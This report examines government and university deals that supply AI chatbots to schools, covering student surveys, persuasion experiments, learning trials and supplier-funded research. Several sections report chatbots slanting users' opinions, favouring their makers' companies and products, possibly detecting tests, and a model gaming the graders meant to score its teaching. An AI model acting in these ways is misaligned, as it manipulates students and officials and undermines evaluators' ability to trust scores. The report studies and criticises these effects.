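San Diego State has surveyed its students every autumn since 2023. According to San Diego State University's *AI Survey*, the response rate was 21 per cent in the first year and 38 per cent in the third, when staff were included. In San Diego State University's *What Can Students Teach Us About AI* (2024), 56 per cent of its students reported a positive effect on their learning. The higher figure of 64 per cent for the whole system, from a year or more later, is hard to compare with this because it covers 22 campuses instead of one and the chatbots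 had improved in the meantime. CSU's researchers repeated the system-wide survey in 2026 and were due to preview the results that September, according to EDUCAUSE's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026). The second round will show whether opinion across the system has improved or worsened, but not how much of any change the licence caused.

CSU students also received mixed messages about AI, and could fear being accused of using a tool the university had given them. The chancellor's office gave everyone ChatGPT, but 18 per cent of faculty respondents forbade AI in their classes, 22 per cent discouraged it, 19 per cent encouraged it and 6 per cent required it. Katie Karroum of the Cal State Student Association told the Los Angeles Times (*A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses*, 2026) that the complaint she hears most from students is about AI detectors, which guess whether a machine wrote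 an essay, and their false results.

### Familiarity without enthusiasm

Greater use of AI does not always make students more favourable to it. Gerard, Macleod and colleagues surveyed students and staff at Ulster University in Northern Ireland each February from 2024 to 2026 for *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026). Students' ratings of their own experience with AI text generators rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale over the two years. But between 2025 and 2026, their agreement that AI has value in education fell by 0.28 points, and their agreement that education uses it for "good and helpful reasons" fell by 0.26.

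Gerard and colleagues suggest that students had run into the tools' limits, inconsistent use by staff, or the wider public argument about AI. They recruited a new sample each year, although earlier participants could answer again, so part of the fall may reflect changes in who took part. The study also covers only one university.

*Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) reports that active use of AI in one course rose from 37 per cent of respondents in 2023 to 92 per cent in 2025, when all respondents rated AI as positive for learning. The percentages are consistent with groups of only a few dozen people. The results may also not apply to other subjects, because chatbots are unusually good at beginners' programming exercises and students can check the answers by running the code.

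Older surveys are also mixed. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) surveyed university computing students and found that, among those who said their attitude had changed, more had become negative than positive. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) found that engineering students used AI more in 2024 than in 2023 but rated its benefit to science slightly lower. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic consequences from AI at 46.7 per cent, though their answers clustered around two figures, one low and one high.

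Students don't need to approve of AI to keep using it. Pitts (2026), in *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, surveyed 229 students and found that their intention to use chatbots for learning depended most directly on how useful they considered them, then on how much they enjoyed them. A supplier could therefore gain lasting customers even among students who think AI is bad for education.

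### What Estonian students think

Estonia's programme sends a stronger official signal than CSU's, because the state changed the law to bring AI into lessons. Estonia also has a baseline from before the programme. *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* (2025) reports a spring 2024 survey of 15,631 pupils in grades 6 to 12, in which older pupils were more aware of the benefits and risks of AI.

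AI Leap's spring discussions with 950 students covered relationships and creativity as well as learning. *Students expect clear rules for using AI*, Jezierski's opinion piece for Estonia's public broadcaster, reports that only 21 per cent of the students thought something they had made with AI was fully their own. About a third turned to AI first when they had a problem, while a fifth did so rarely or never. The students thought it unfair when a teacher used AI to prepare materials but banned pupils from using it.

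According to Õpetajate Leht, students told the organisers that they preferred a chatbot partly because they feared making mistakes in front of people who might belittle them, whereas a robot doesn't laugh. They also worried that an assistant that always takes the user's side would weaken their social skills. They thought homework had lost part of its purpose, and some proposed making it voluntary or replacing written work with oral answers.

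In the 33 interviews at five schools, students often regarded teachers who used AI sensibly as innovative but mostly viewed its use by students negatively, whatever the purpose. Some feared that using AI would make them stupid or make them look unable to cope alone. Few were firm supporters, and most were neutral or cautious. The largest group cared mainly about results and trusted AI's answers but checked them (Õpetajate Leht, June 2026).

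AI Leap was studying its own programme. It ran the discussions with two youth organisations, and one of its interns did the interviews. The findings are unflattering, though, so the organisers probably didn't filter them heavily. The interviews took place between February and April, soon after students got the app, so they reflect attitudes students already had more than any the programme created. By then, state endorsement had not made AI respectable among teenagers.

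### Assistants that shift opinions

Students can distrust AI in general and still absorb what it tells them about a particular subject. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this. In them, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which were instructed to argue for a set position. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, four versions of leading models from OpenAI and xAI moved opinion by 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, in conversations that averaged nine minutes.

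A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate persuasive effect, so about four points of a ten-point shift would remain. Models were most persuasive when their replies included many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Using information about the individual user added less than one point. A chatbot with access to four years of a student's work may therefore be little better at changing her political views than one with no information about her.

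AI can influence people's actions as well as their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), 14,779 British adults talked to models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour, such as whether participants signed a real petition with their own name and email address.

In all these experiments, researchers had told the chatbot to persuade, which no ministry is known to have done. Studies of slanted text that doesn't openly argue are a closer match for a classroom. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results, some with an AI summary that stressed either the health harms or the benefits of a publicly debated topic. Readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards the summary they saw. Google's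 school version of Search will include AI summaries.

Writing assistants are closer still to schoolwork. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and standardised testing while an assistant suggested ways to finish their sentences, all slanted to one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the side the suggestions favoured. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, they did not notice the change. The project grew out of an experiment described in Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing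 with it.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. Writers accepted only the suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant had already narrowed the options. They felt in control because they rejected some ideas, but they never saw the ones the assistant left out. The study was not designed to establish causation, and its assistant was deliberately opinionated. A pupil who asks a neutral tutor for three arguments about nuclear power is in a milder version of the same position.

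### How chatbots describe their makers

A student may well ask a school's chatbot about the company behind it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested how 21 models from seven companies discuss bad news about AI companies. They gave the models 206 negative news stories and asked 25 kinds of question about them, such as whether the story is right or how it reflects on the company. Other models scored how favourable the replies were, from 1 to 5.

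A favourable answer about OpenAI from an OpenAI model doesn't prove favouritism, since the story might be trivial or the model might answer favourably about every company. Finke and Casper therefore compared such answers with those other companies' models gave about the same stories, and with those the same model gave about other companies' stories. The resulting score measures how much extra favour a company's models show their maker. A score of 1 would mean total loyalty, 0 none, and a negative score extra harshness.

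| Company | Extra favour to its maker | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

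OpenAI's bias is too small for a student to notice in one conversation. xAI's is four times as large, which matters in El Salvador, where pupils may have no other chatbot at school to compare with Grok. The newest models were the least biased at all four companies that showed an effect. Companies may be correcting the problem, or newer models may be better at detecting tests. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies intended the bias, caused it by accident, or had nothing to do with it.

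One of the 25 questions is whether a story is a reason to regulate the company more. DeepSeek's newest model, given a report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, replied that the allegation was no reason for more regulation and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits over copyright. Finke and Casper chose this as the model's most extreme answer, so it is not typical. No published test seems to have compared models' answers about regulating AI in general, the question on which all the suppliers have the same interest.

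Other tests have found smaller or inconsistent effects. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that the kind of AI they are built on will lead to human-level AI by 2035, after reading a post tagged with a company's name. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 per cent higher when the tag was Anthropic. OpenAI's models did not change their estimates, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9 per cent lower when the tag was Google. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* found that OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models ranked their own company's products on average 0.2 places higher than test results justified. A graduate who asks the university's chatbot which chatbot to subscribe to would get advice slightly biased towards its maker's products.

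The bias may depend on the identity a model is given. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models told true or false identities preferred whichever company matched the identity. A national assistant with its own name, such as Jordan's Siraj or Estonia's Iti, might therefore favor OpenAI less than ChatGPT does. Nobody appears to have tested this, though either ministry could do so cheaply with Finke and Casper's published questions.

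Political slant also varies with a model's country of origin. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government's positions, while other models mostly opposed them. Changing the language of the question altered the answers more than any other method tested, so tests in English are a poor guide to what pupils will read in Arabic or Estonian. This strengthens the case for testing models after each update for the drift in values that Estonia's ethics centre warned about.

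### What a textbook reform did

Experiments with chatbots follow people for weeks at most. The best long-run evidence that school materials change beliefs comes from textbooks. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) studies a reform in which the Chinese government rewrote the politics textbooks for senior secondary schools, partly to improve students' opinion of the state. Provinces introduced the new books in different years between 2004 and 2010.

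The economists surveyed about 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, some of whom had used the old books and some the new. They used difference-in-differences, as the study of medical schools' gift rules did. They compared students who started senior secondary school just before their province changed books with students who started just after, using provinces that did not change books at that time as the comparison group.

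Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, were more likely to regard China as democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets. The effects were a fraction of a standard deviation. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, for example, would move an average student from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 58th. The evidence on behaviour was mixed, and the textbooks did not change every attitude the government had targeted.

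These students attended one of China's most selective universities and answered within a few years of leaving school, so the study does not show whether the effect lasts into middle age or holds for the average pupil. Some may also have given the answers they thought safest. Slant in a chatbot would probably have less effect than slant in a textbook, because every pupil reads the same textbook and is examined on it, whereas a chatbot gives each pupil different answers and few schools will ever examine pupils on those. But a chatbot's slant would be harder to detect. Parents and historians could compare the two editions of the Chinese textbooks line by line, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with two versions of ChatGPT.

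### Teaching students to be wary

AI literacy lessons might protect students from these effects. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, one using GPT-4.1 on housing policy and the other using Grok 4.5 on 15 political questions. Before talking to the chatbot, some participants saw a short warning that models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in their opinions by about 48 per cent and did not significantly reduce their trust in AI overall.

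Warnings had no effect in the writing-assistant experiments, whether people got them before or after the task. This may be because a conversation with a chatbot looks like an argument, so a forewarned person knows when to resist, while someone accepting a suggested sentence ending is thinking about the sentence. If so, schools would protect essay-writers better by having them write down their own ideas before opening the assistant than by telling them it may be biased.

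AI literacy lessons can also raise confidence in the technology. Children in the workshop described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) built their own chatbots. Afterward, they understood AI better and were more aware that it makes things up, but they also believed more strongly in its abilities. The before-and-after surveys had no comparison group, but the increase in confidence is plausible, since people who build something that works are likely to be impressed by it.

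*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, 2025) found that adults who know less about AI are usually keener to use it and more likely to find it magical. This suggests that a supplier that pays for thorough lessons on how models work may make its future customers harder to impress. Lessons in writing prompts carry less of that risk, because students can take them and still find AI magical.

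### Refusal and its critics

Some students don't want to use AI, and an agreement that covers everyone makes this harder to treat as an ordinary choice. Martha Kenney, who helped write the petition against CSU's renewal, told NPR that refusal needs to be "a position that's on the table". She cited AI's environmental harm and the use of copyrighted work to train it. Her colleague Jennifer Trainor, who teaches English at San Francisco State, said resistance is growing among students there and some won't use AI at all.

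Other students objected to AI after using it. A computer science student at San José State, whom NPR calls H, used chatbots first for emails and then for programming assignments, but stopped when she found she was leaning on them instead of learning the basics. Landon Block, a political science student at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo, told the Los Angeles Times that he had used his university account once. He too mentioned the environment, as well as the risk of losing skills. Students who refuse AI for such reasons are often making a judgement about learning, which a university has good reason to respect.

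Zach Justus, who directs faculty development at Chico State, thinks that teachers at least need to address AI. "If we ignore it, we are not doing our jobs," he told NPR. Students will meet AI at work, and 58 per cent of CSU's student respondents expected it to be essential in their careers. Students whose teachers never mention it learn about it from classmates and advertising. Justus's case is strongest for students with no other source of guidance, and first-generation students were keener on formal training than other students, at 53 per cent against 45 per cent.

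The two positions are closer than the dispute over the contract suggests, because neither would leave students ignorant about AI. For Justus, redesigning a course to keep AI out is a way of facing it. Trainor makes her students plan and draft by hand in class, teaches them about the ethical questions, and lets them edit with AI if they reflect on what it changed. The positions differ over whether a university should supply the product to everyone. Kenney's reasons are stronger on this question, because one student's abstention does nothing about data centres or copyright, while a whole university system can refuse to buy the product.

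The case against refusing to use AI depends partly on how quickly people can pick up the skills later. A student who abstains for four years loses little if she can learn to use a chatbot well in a few weeks, but if good use takes years of practice, she could miss out on a job, and the poorest students would be the worst placed to catch up. No study has settled this, and the tools change so fast that skills learned in the first year may be out of date by the fourth.

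CSU does not make students open an account, so they can easily refuse AI until a course requires it, as 6 per cent of faculty respondents' courses do. Students there also want more say in AI policy, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State students widely use AI but they mistrust the results* (2026). A university could let students keep refusing by requiring any course that sets work with AI to offer an equivalent task without it. This would take teachers some time, but other students could still use the tool.

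## How the agreements reach officials and the evidence they rely on

Students judge AI mainly by using it, but the ministers and officials who sign agreements on their behalf also meet the supplier's staff at conferences, in joint research projects and in briefings about their own country. Much of what these officials know about a programme's progress comes from the company that sells it.

### Networks, briefings and pledges

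OpenAI's Education for Countries offers ministries a place in a network of governments and researchers who share insights and, in OpenAI's words, "highlight successful deployments". Few education ministries employ anyone who has run a national software rollout, so the experience of Estonia or Jordan is useful to them. But OpenAI picks the members, and all of them have accepted its offer, so officials in the network are unlikely to hear from a ministry that considered ChatGPT Edu and chose something else.

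Arguments also spread through the network. OpenAI's launch announcement in January 2026 stated that nearly 40 per cent of workers' core skills would change by 2030, largely because of AI, and the Slovak Ministry of Education gives the same figure and cause in its own account of joining. The figure appears to come from the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, in which employers expected 39 per cent of core skills to change, down from 44 per cent two years earlier. The survey covered ageing populations, trade tensions and the green transition as well as technology, so the ministry gave its readers a stronger argument for AI in schools than the survey supports.

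OpenAI also briefs governments on its own data. In June 2026 a delegation showed Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, how his country ranked in ChatGPT use per person, well ahead of Kyrgyzstan (52nd) and Uzbekistan (58th), according to The Astana Times' *OpenAI Highlights Strong AI Growth and Adoption in Kazakhstan*. Osborne makes a similar comparison across more than 70 countries and warns that those that fall behind may struggle to catch up. Only OpenAI can produce such rankings, and they count only ChatGPT. A country whose people mostly used Gemini or DeepSeek would rank low however much AI they used, and a minister who wanted to raise its rank would have to get more people to use ChatGPT.

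In the United States, companies made public promises to the White House. An executive order of April 2025 created a task force on AI education and told it to set up partnerships with the private sector. On 30 June the White House (2025) announced the first signatories of its "Pledge to America's Youth". THE Journal's *More than 60 Organizations Sign White House Pledge to Support AI Education* (2025) named Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. The signatories promised to provide grants, curricula, tools, teacher training "and/or" expertise for four years, so a company can keep its promise by giving schools only its own product.

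Some signatories gave more than that. Anthropic, which signed in August, put $1 million over three years into picoCTF, a cybersecurity programme for school pupils that Carnegie Mellon University runs and that does not teach them to use any company's chatbot. The list in the White House's *Pledge to America’s Youth* (2025) also includes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, so signing did not require uncritical support for AI. Still, most of the organisations working alongside the task force had something to sell to schools or an interest in how the federal government would regulate them. Michael Kratsios, who chaired the task force, described the companies in the White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025) as leaders "putting America's future first".

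### Slovakia: buyer, user and research partner

Slovakia's education ministry buys from OpenAI, uses its tools for the ministry's own work and plans research with it. In January 2026 it paid about €1.57 million for 20,000 ChatGPT Edu licences, according to *Education Ministry Buys 20,000 ChatGPT-Edu Licences For Teachers*, a report by the Slovak state news agency TASR. The licences covered 2026 and went to students and staff at faculties that train teachers. They cost about €78.50 each, or €6.50 a month, more than four times what CSU pays after its renewal. The education minister, Tomáš Drucker, called the purchase the start of a strategic partnership, and six days later OpenAI named Slovakia among the first members of Education for Countries.

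In March Drucker attended OpenAI's meeting of partner countries in the United States, with delegates from two technical universities and an AI research institute. The delegation also visited the chip company Nvidia to discuss supercomputing and simulations of energy systems, an area in which Slovakia has expertise from its nuclear industry. A minister on such a trip stands to gain more than chatbots from good relations with American technology companies. According to the Slovak Ministry of Education, Drucker argued during the trip that schools could not wait for perfect solutions and that unprepared teachers would widen the gap between schools.

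The Slovak Ministry of Education has published a framework of the AI skills it expects of teachers. It covers five areas: wellbeing, ethics and law, how AI works, teaching with AI, and using AI for administration and professional development. Each area has three levels, from basic safe use to leading other teachers. The framework builds on one from UNESCO, the UN's education agency. The ministry says the framework will gradually feed into the professional standards that set out what teachers should be able to do at each career stage, and that universities will have to change their teacher-training courses to match.

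In May 2026 OpenAI reported that a ministry team had used Workspace Agents, its tool for handing multi-step office work to AI, to draft the revised standards, cutting months of work to hours. OpenAI did not report how much of the draft the ministry kept.

The framework limits how far the tool could have pushed the standards in a supplier's favour. People wrote the framework before the tool drafted the standards, and it puts more weight than UNESCO's does on mental health, dependence on digital tools and misinformation, which an AI company would be unlikely to choose to emphasise. An official could check each line of the draft against it. But a standard is more detailed than a framework, and the tool had to add that detail. It might, for instance, have turned "uses AI in a pedagogically meaningful way" into a list of tasks that a chatbot does well. The drafters would have found it easier to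 correct what was there than to notice what was missing, like the writers who could reject an assistant's suggestions but never saw the ideas it left out.

The time saved is also hard to value, because the months spent on a teaching standard go partly to typing and partly to arguing about what a good teacher does. If the agents replaced only the typing, the ministry gained a great deal. Publishing the first draft and the instructions given to the agents would let teachers see whether the agents also replaced some of the argument.

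On 12 May Drucker announced that about 80,000 primary and secondary teachers would get access to ChatGPT Edu. Teachers could choose whether to use it, the state would pay only for licences they used, and OpenAI would not train its models on data from Slovak schools, according to TASR's *Drucker*. Paying by use is a better term than CSU's fixed fee.

By October the offer had widened, and schools could order free staff access to the paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Mistral, a French company's chatbot (Noviny.sk's *ChatGPT, Gemini či Copilot zadarmo?* (2026)). Ten days later they had ordered almost 150,000 licences (Teraz.sk's *Školy si objednali už takmer 150.000 AI licencií* (2026)). That is nearly two for each of the 80,000 teachers, so many people probably asked for more than one tool, though other school staff could order too. The licences were free, so the orders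 don't show that anyone will use the tools. The first of the four, apparently Copilot, reached teachers in mid-November (Teraz.sk's *Učiteľom sa sprístupňuje prvý zo štyroch bezplatných nástrojov AI* (2026)).

Slovakia's officials had as much contact with OpenAI as any in Europe outside Estonia, and within a year they were also paying its competitors. The contact evidently did not stop them from considering other suppliers. It may have made them keener on AI in general, since they moved from 20,000 licences to an offer for every teacher in the country in nine months, before any research on the pilot had come out.

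The Slovak Ministry of Education called the pilot with the teacher-training faculties a success that showed how AI could strengthen future teachers' digital skills. In the same announcement, it introduced a study of how AI tools affect university students' results, which the two technical universities will carry out with OpenAI's support. The ministry did not strictly prejudge the study, because its claim was about digital skills rather than students' results, but it committed to including all teachers before the study could produce any findings.

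### Nine in ten, and five hours a week

In the meantime, the figures officials had came from surveys. In the two that OpenAI cited in May, nine in ten educators in Kazakhstan found ChatGPT Edu useful, and Slovak university educators reported saving around five hours a week. OpenAI did not say who ran either survey or give the response rates.

The response rate alone could change the meaning of "nine in ten". Suppose 30 per cent of the people invited answered, and 90 per cent of those found the tool useful. That is 27 per cent of everyone invited. Nobody knows what the other 70 per cent think, so the true share could be anywhere from 27 to 97 per cent. It is probably towards the upper end if people ignored the survey because they were busy, and towards the lower end if they ignored it because they had never opened the account.

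Many people in Kazakhstan might not have opened the tool. The country is distributing 165,000 free licences, including 100,000 to educators in preschools, schools and vocational colleges and 62,800 to university staff and administrators, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Moves Early on AI in Education Through OpenAI Partnership*. The 44,000 educators active in the first month were 27 per cent of that total, though some intended recipients may not have received their licences yet. If the survey reached mainly active users, it left out most of the people for whom Kazakhstan had obtained the tool.

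The Slovak figure of five hours saved a week is weak for a different reason. It depends on lecturers guessing how long their work would have taken without the chatbot. The experienced programmers who believed that AI had made them faster, when it had slowed them down, were making the same kind of guess. Estonian schoolteachers estimated that they saved 1.8 hours a week. Across 80,000 Slovak teachers, five hours a week would equal the work of 10,000 full-time staff, and 1.8 hours would equal that of 3,600. A finance ministry choosing between paying for licences and paying for more teachers would need to know which estimate is more accurate.

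Neither survey had a comparison group, although a rollout makes one easy to arrange. A ministry that can't supply every school at once can choose by lottery which schools go first, ask teachers in both groups to record their hours in a diary for a few weeks, and compare the results. The study would add little to the cost of the licences.

A buyer's own survey can be more informative than a supplier's. *ChatGPT Edu Pilot Findings Report*, by Duckett, Clark and colleagues (2025), covers their pilot at Virginia Tech, an American university. It breaks down respondents by role and records the tool's drawbacks and benefits. The team was advising an employer on what to do next, so it had reason to look for problems.

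In April 2026, university teachers and researchers in Kazakhstan began training to build their own assistants on ChatGPT Edu. El.kz's *Teachers lose effectiveness when ignore AI, Kazakh Ministry of Science* reported that Sayasat Nurbek, the minister of science and higher education, said the programme would measure the effect on the quality of learning and the ministry would revise teaching methods accordingly. Both he and OpenAI had already drawn conclusions about that effect. Nurbek said that an educator who had not mastered AI tools "objectively loses the ability to teach effectively". OpenAI's regional education lead, Valerie Focke, told The Astana Times that she was more than confident of success and that the company could deliver "net positive learning outcomes".

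### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI accepts that satisfaction surveys do not measure learning. As an alternative, it developed the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the suite, which scores students' conversations with the chatbot and combines the scores with tests.

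Take a student who asks for help with a quadratic equation. The suite works roughly as follows:

1. System instructions set how the chatbot should teach, for example by asking her for the first step.
2. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, search the conversation, from which names have been removed, for "learning moments". They might mark the point where she gets a sign wrong and label it as an error that she went on to correct.
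3. Graders score each moment on whether she achieved what she was trying to do and whether the chatbot's replies followed good teaching practice.
4. Other graders compare her conversations over several months to see whether she persists longer with hard problems or plans her work better.
5. She takes standard tests of abilities such as critical thinking and memory before, during and after the period in which she has access. If her school agrees, the researchers can add exam marks, classroom observations or attendance.

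A ministry would learn much more from scored conversations than from a count of accounts. An exam can show that two students scored 60, but not that one worked through her mistakes while the other copied answers. Scored conversations could also show which subjects the assistant teaches badly.

However, the conversations contain only what a student does in ChatGPT. A student who closes the app and finishes the problem on paper has probably learned more than one who asks for another hint, but leaves less evidence of engagement. OpenAI counts the frequency of teaching interactions as part of "productive engagement", even though students should eventually need a good tutor's help less often.

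OpenAI also wants to use the suite to improve its models. If it trains a model to do well on the graders, the model may learn what they reward without teaching any better, as a school can raise its test scores by drilling pupils for the test. The scores would then become less reliable as they rose. Independent tests and exam results would guard against this, provided that OpenAI does not train its models to do well on those too. The company intends to release the suite publicly after validating it, mainly through the Estonian trial. Outside researchers could then run the same graders on conversations with a rival's chatbot, a comparison that no ministry can make today.

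The idea for the suite came from a trial of study mode. OpenAI randomly assigned more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics to one of two versions of study mode or to ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher than the control group. In neuroscience, their advantage was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

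The inclusion of the neuroscience result is some evidence that the company reported honestly, because a company writing only for publicity would have left it out. But the trial compared study mode with no chatbot at all. Most students already have a chatbot, so a ministry needs to know whether study mode is better for them than ordinary ChatGPT, and this trial can't answer that.

### Scores with the tool and scores without it

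The best-known independent experiment on that question is dated, because it used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey one of two chatbots, or none, for maths practice. One worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had instructions to protect learning, including teacher-written hints. During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary version and 127 per cent higher with the tutor version than without a chatbot. In a later exam without chatbots, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had one. The tutor version largely prevented this loss, but it did not leave students better at maths than the control group.

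An official who saw only the practice grades would have bought either product, but the exam results gave no reason to buy either. The practice grades measure how well students do with a chatbot, which is what employers care about and perhaps part of what schools should care about. The exam measures what students can do alone, which is still what most school qualifications certify.

Later trials with newer models are more encouraging, though not uniformly. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective American college, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it. They randomly allowed or forbade AI, mainly ordinary ChatGPT with no teaching instructions. On a test that everyone then took without AI, students who had been allowed it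 scored 0.28 standard deviations higher. On a surprise test a week later, the gap was 0.21, and the students who had been allowed AI also wrote better essays without it.

How students used the chatbot seems to explain much of the difference from the Turkish experiment. Among the Middlebury students who used AI, 61 per cent worked with it, mostly asking it to explain things. Only 9 per cent had it do the work, and their gains had faded a week later. In the Turkish classrooms, many students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. Middlebury's students also had unusually good grades, and those with AI spent as long on the task, on average, as those without it.

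The week-later test result is less certain than the immediate one, because a gap that large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100 if AI had no effect. Some students with AI broke the rules in the first test, and excluding those who admitted it lowers the immediate gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29.

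AI tutors given careful instructions do well in short trials. In a Harvard physics course, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned more than twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a class with active exercises. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a tutor that a campus runs on its own computers, cautions that neither this result nor the Turkish one supports a general claim about AI tutoring, because each study tested one design in one setting.

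*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on a first test, but not the questions on the second. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, meaning that any difference was smaller than 0.25 standard deviations. That margin is wider than the average effect of AI in the pooled studies. Matching a human tutor is still impressive, and for students who can't afford one, it matters far more than the width of the margin.

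Other recent studies found a milder version of the Turkish pattern. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) studied a university course on mathematical proofs in which one group of students got a chatbot several weeks before the other. The first group's homework scores rose by a standardised 0.23, and the gap vanished once the second group had the chatbot too. Exam scores did not improve. The June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found evidence of pupils skipping the effort, which one of its researchers called "cognitive surrender", according to FutureEd's *From the Field*.

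| Study | Tool | With the tool | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Ordinary chatbot | Practice grades 48% higher | Exam 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Chatbot with teaching instructions | Practice grades 127% higher | About level with the control group |
| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | Ordinary ChatGPT | Essay 0.34 SD better | Test 0.28 SD better at once, 0.21 a week later |
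| *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* | Course chatbot | Homework 0.23 better (standardised) | No gain in exams |
| OpenAI, study mode | Chatbot with teaching instructions | — | Exam about 15% higher in one subject, no clear gain in the other |
| *StudentBench* | AI tutor | — | Same gain as with a human tutor |

The longest of these studies followed students for part of a school year, which is shorter than a campus licence lasts. They also measured the effect of offering students a tool while researchers watched, whereas most pupils under a national agreement will use it at home.

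The closest match to a government programme is a World Bank trial in Nigeria of six weeks of after-school English sessions, in which teachers guided pupils in using Microsoft Copilot (Martín De Simone and colleagues, 2025). Pupils who got a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test covering English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The other pupils got no extra sessions, so the trial shows that such a programme can work but doesn't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of six more weeks of teaching.

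Ordinary grades are a poor substitute for trials like these, because students may earn them with AI's help. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) reviews two studies of grades after ChatGPT's release. In one, average marks rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied on take-home work, compared with the same students' marks in other courses. In the other, grades in a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks rose by 0.12 points on the American four-point scale relative to a course with none. If coursework marks rose a year after a ministry introduced a chatbot, that would therefore be almost no evidence that pupils had learned more.

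### Who pays for the research

The Middlebury trial needed no permission from OpenAI because the college paid for it and the researchers logged students into ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Much other research on AI in education depends on suppliers. OpenAI's NextGenAI programme gives 15 institutions an average of about $3.3 million each. They include Harvard, MIT, Oxford and California State University, which had signed its ChatGPT contract weeks before the programme launched. Most of the projects OpenAI described at the launch apply its models to other problems, such as diagnosing rare diseases or transcribing old library texts. OpenAI also supports work at San Diego State and other universities on how AI shapes students' studies and career choices.

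Evidence from other fields suggests that company funding affects a study's findings even when the company doesn't write them. Rebecca Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, compared studies in the US government's database of education research. When a programme's developer had carried out or commissioned the study, the measured benefit was roughly 70 per cent larger than in independent studies, and better programmes did not seem to explain the difference. An official could use this as a rough discount, treating a gain of 0.17 standard deviations in a developer's study as equivalent to about 0.10 in an independent one.

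Medicine has the largest body of evidence on how sponsorship affects research. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), found that studies of drugs and medical devices were 27 per cent more likely to report a favourable result if the manufacturer had sponsored them, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of rigour. A company can honestly get a good result by choosing a weak comparison, testing where it expects to do well, or not publishing unfavourable results. For example, a trial that compares ChatGPT's study mode with Google Search is sound, but it is an easier test than a comparison with ordinary ChatGPT.

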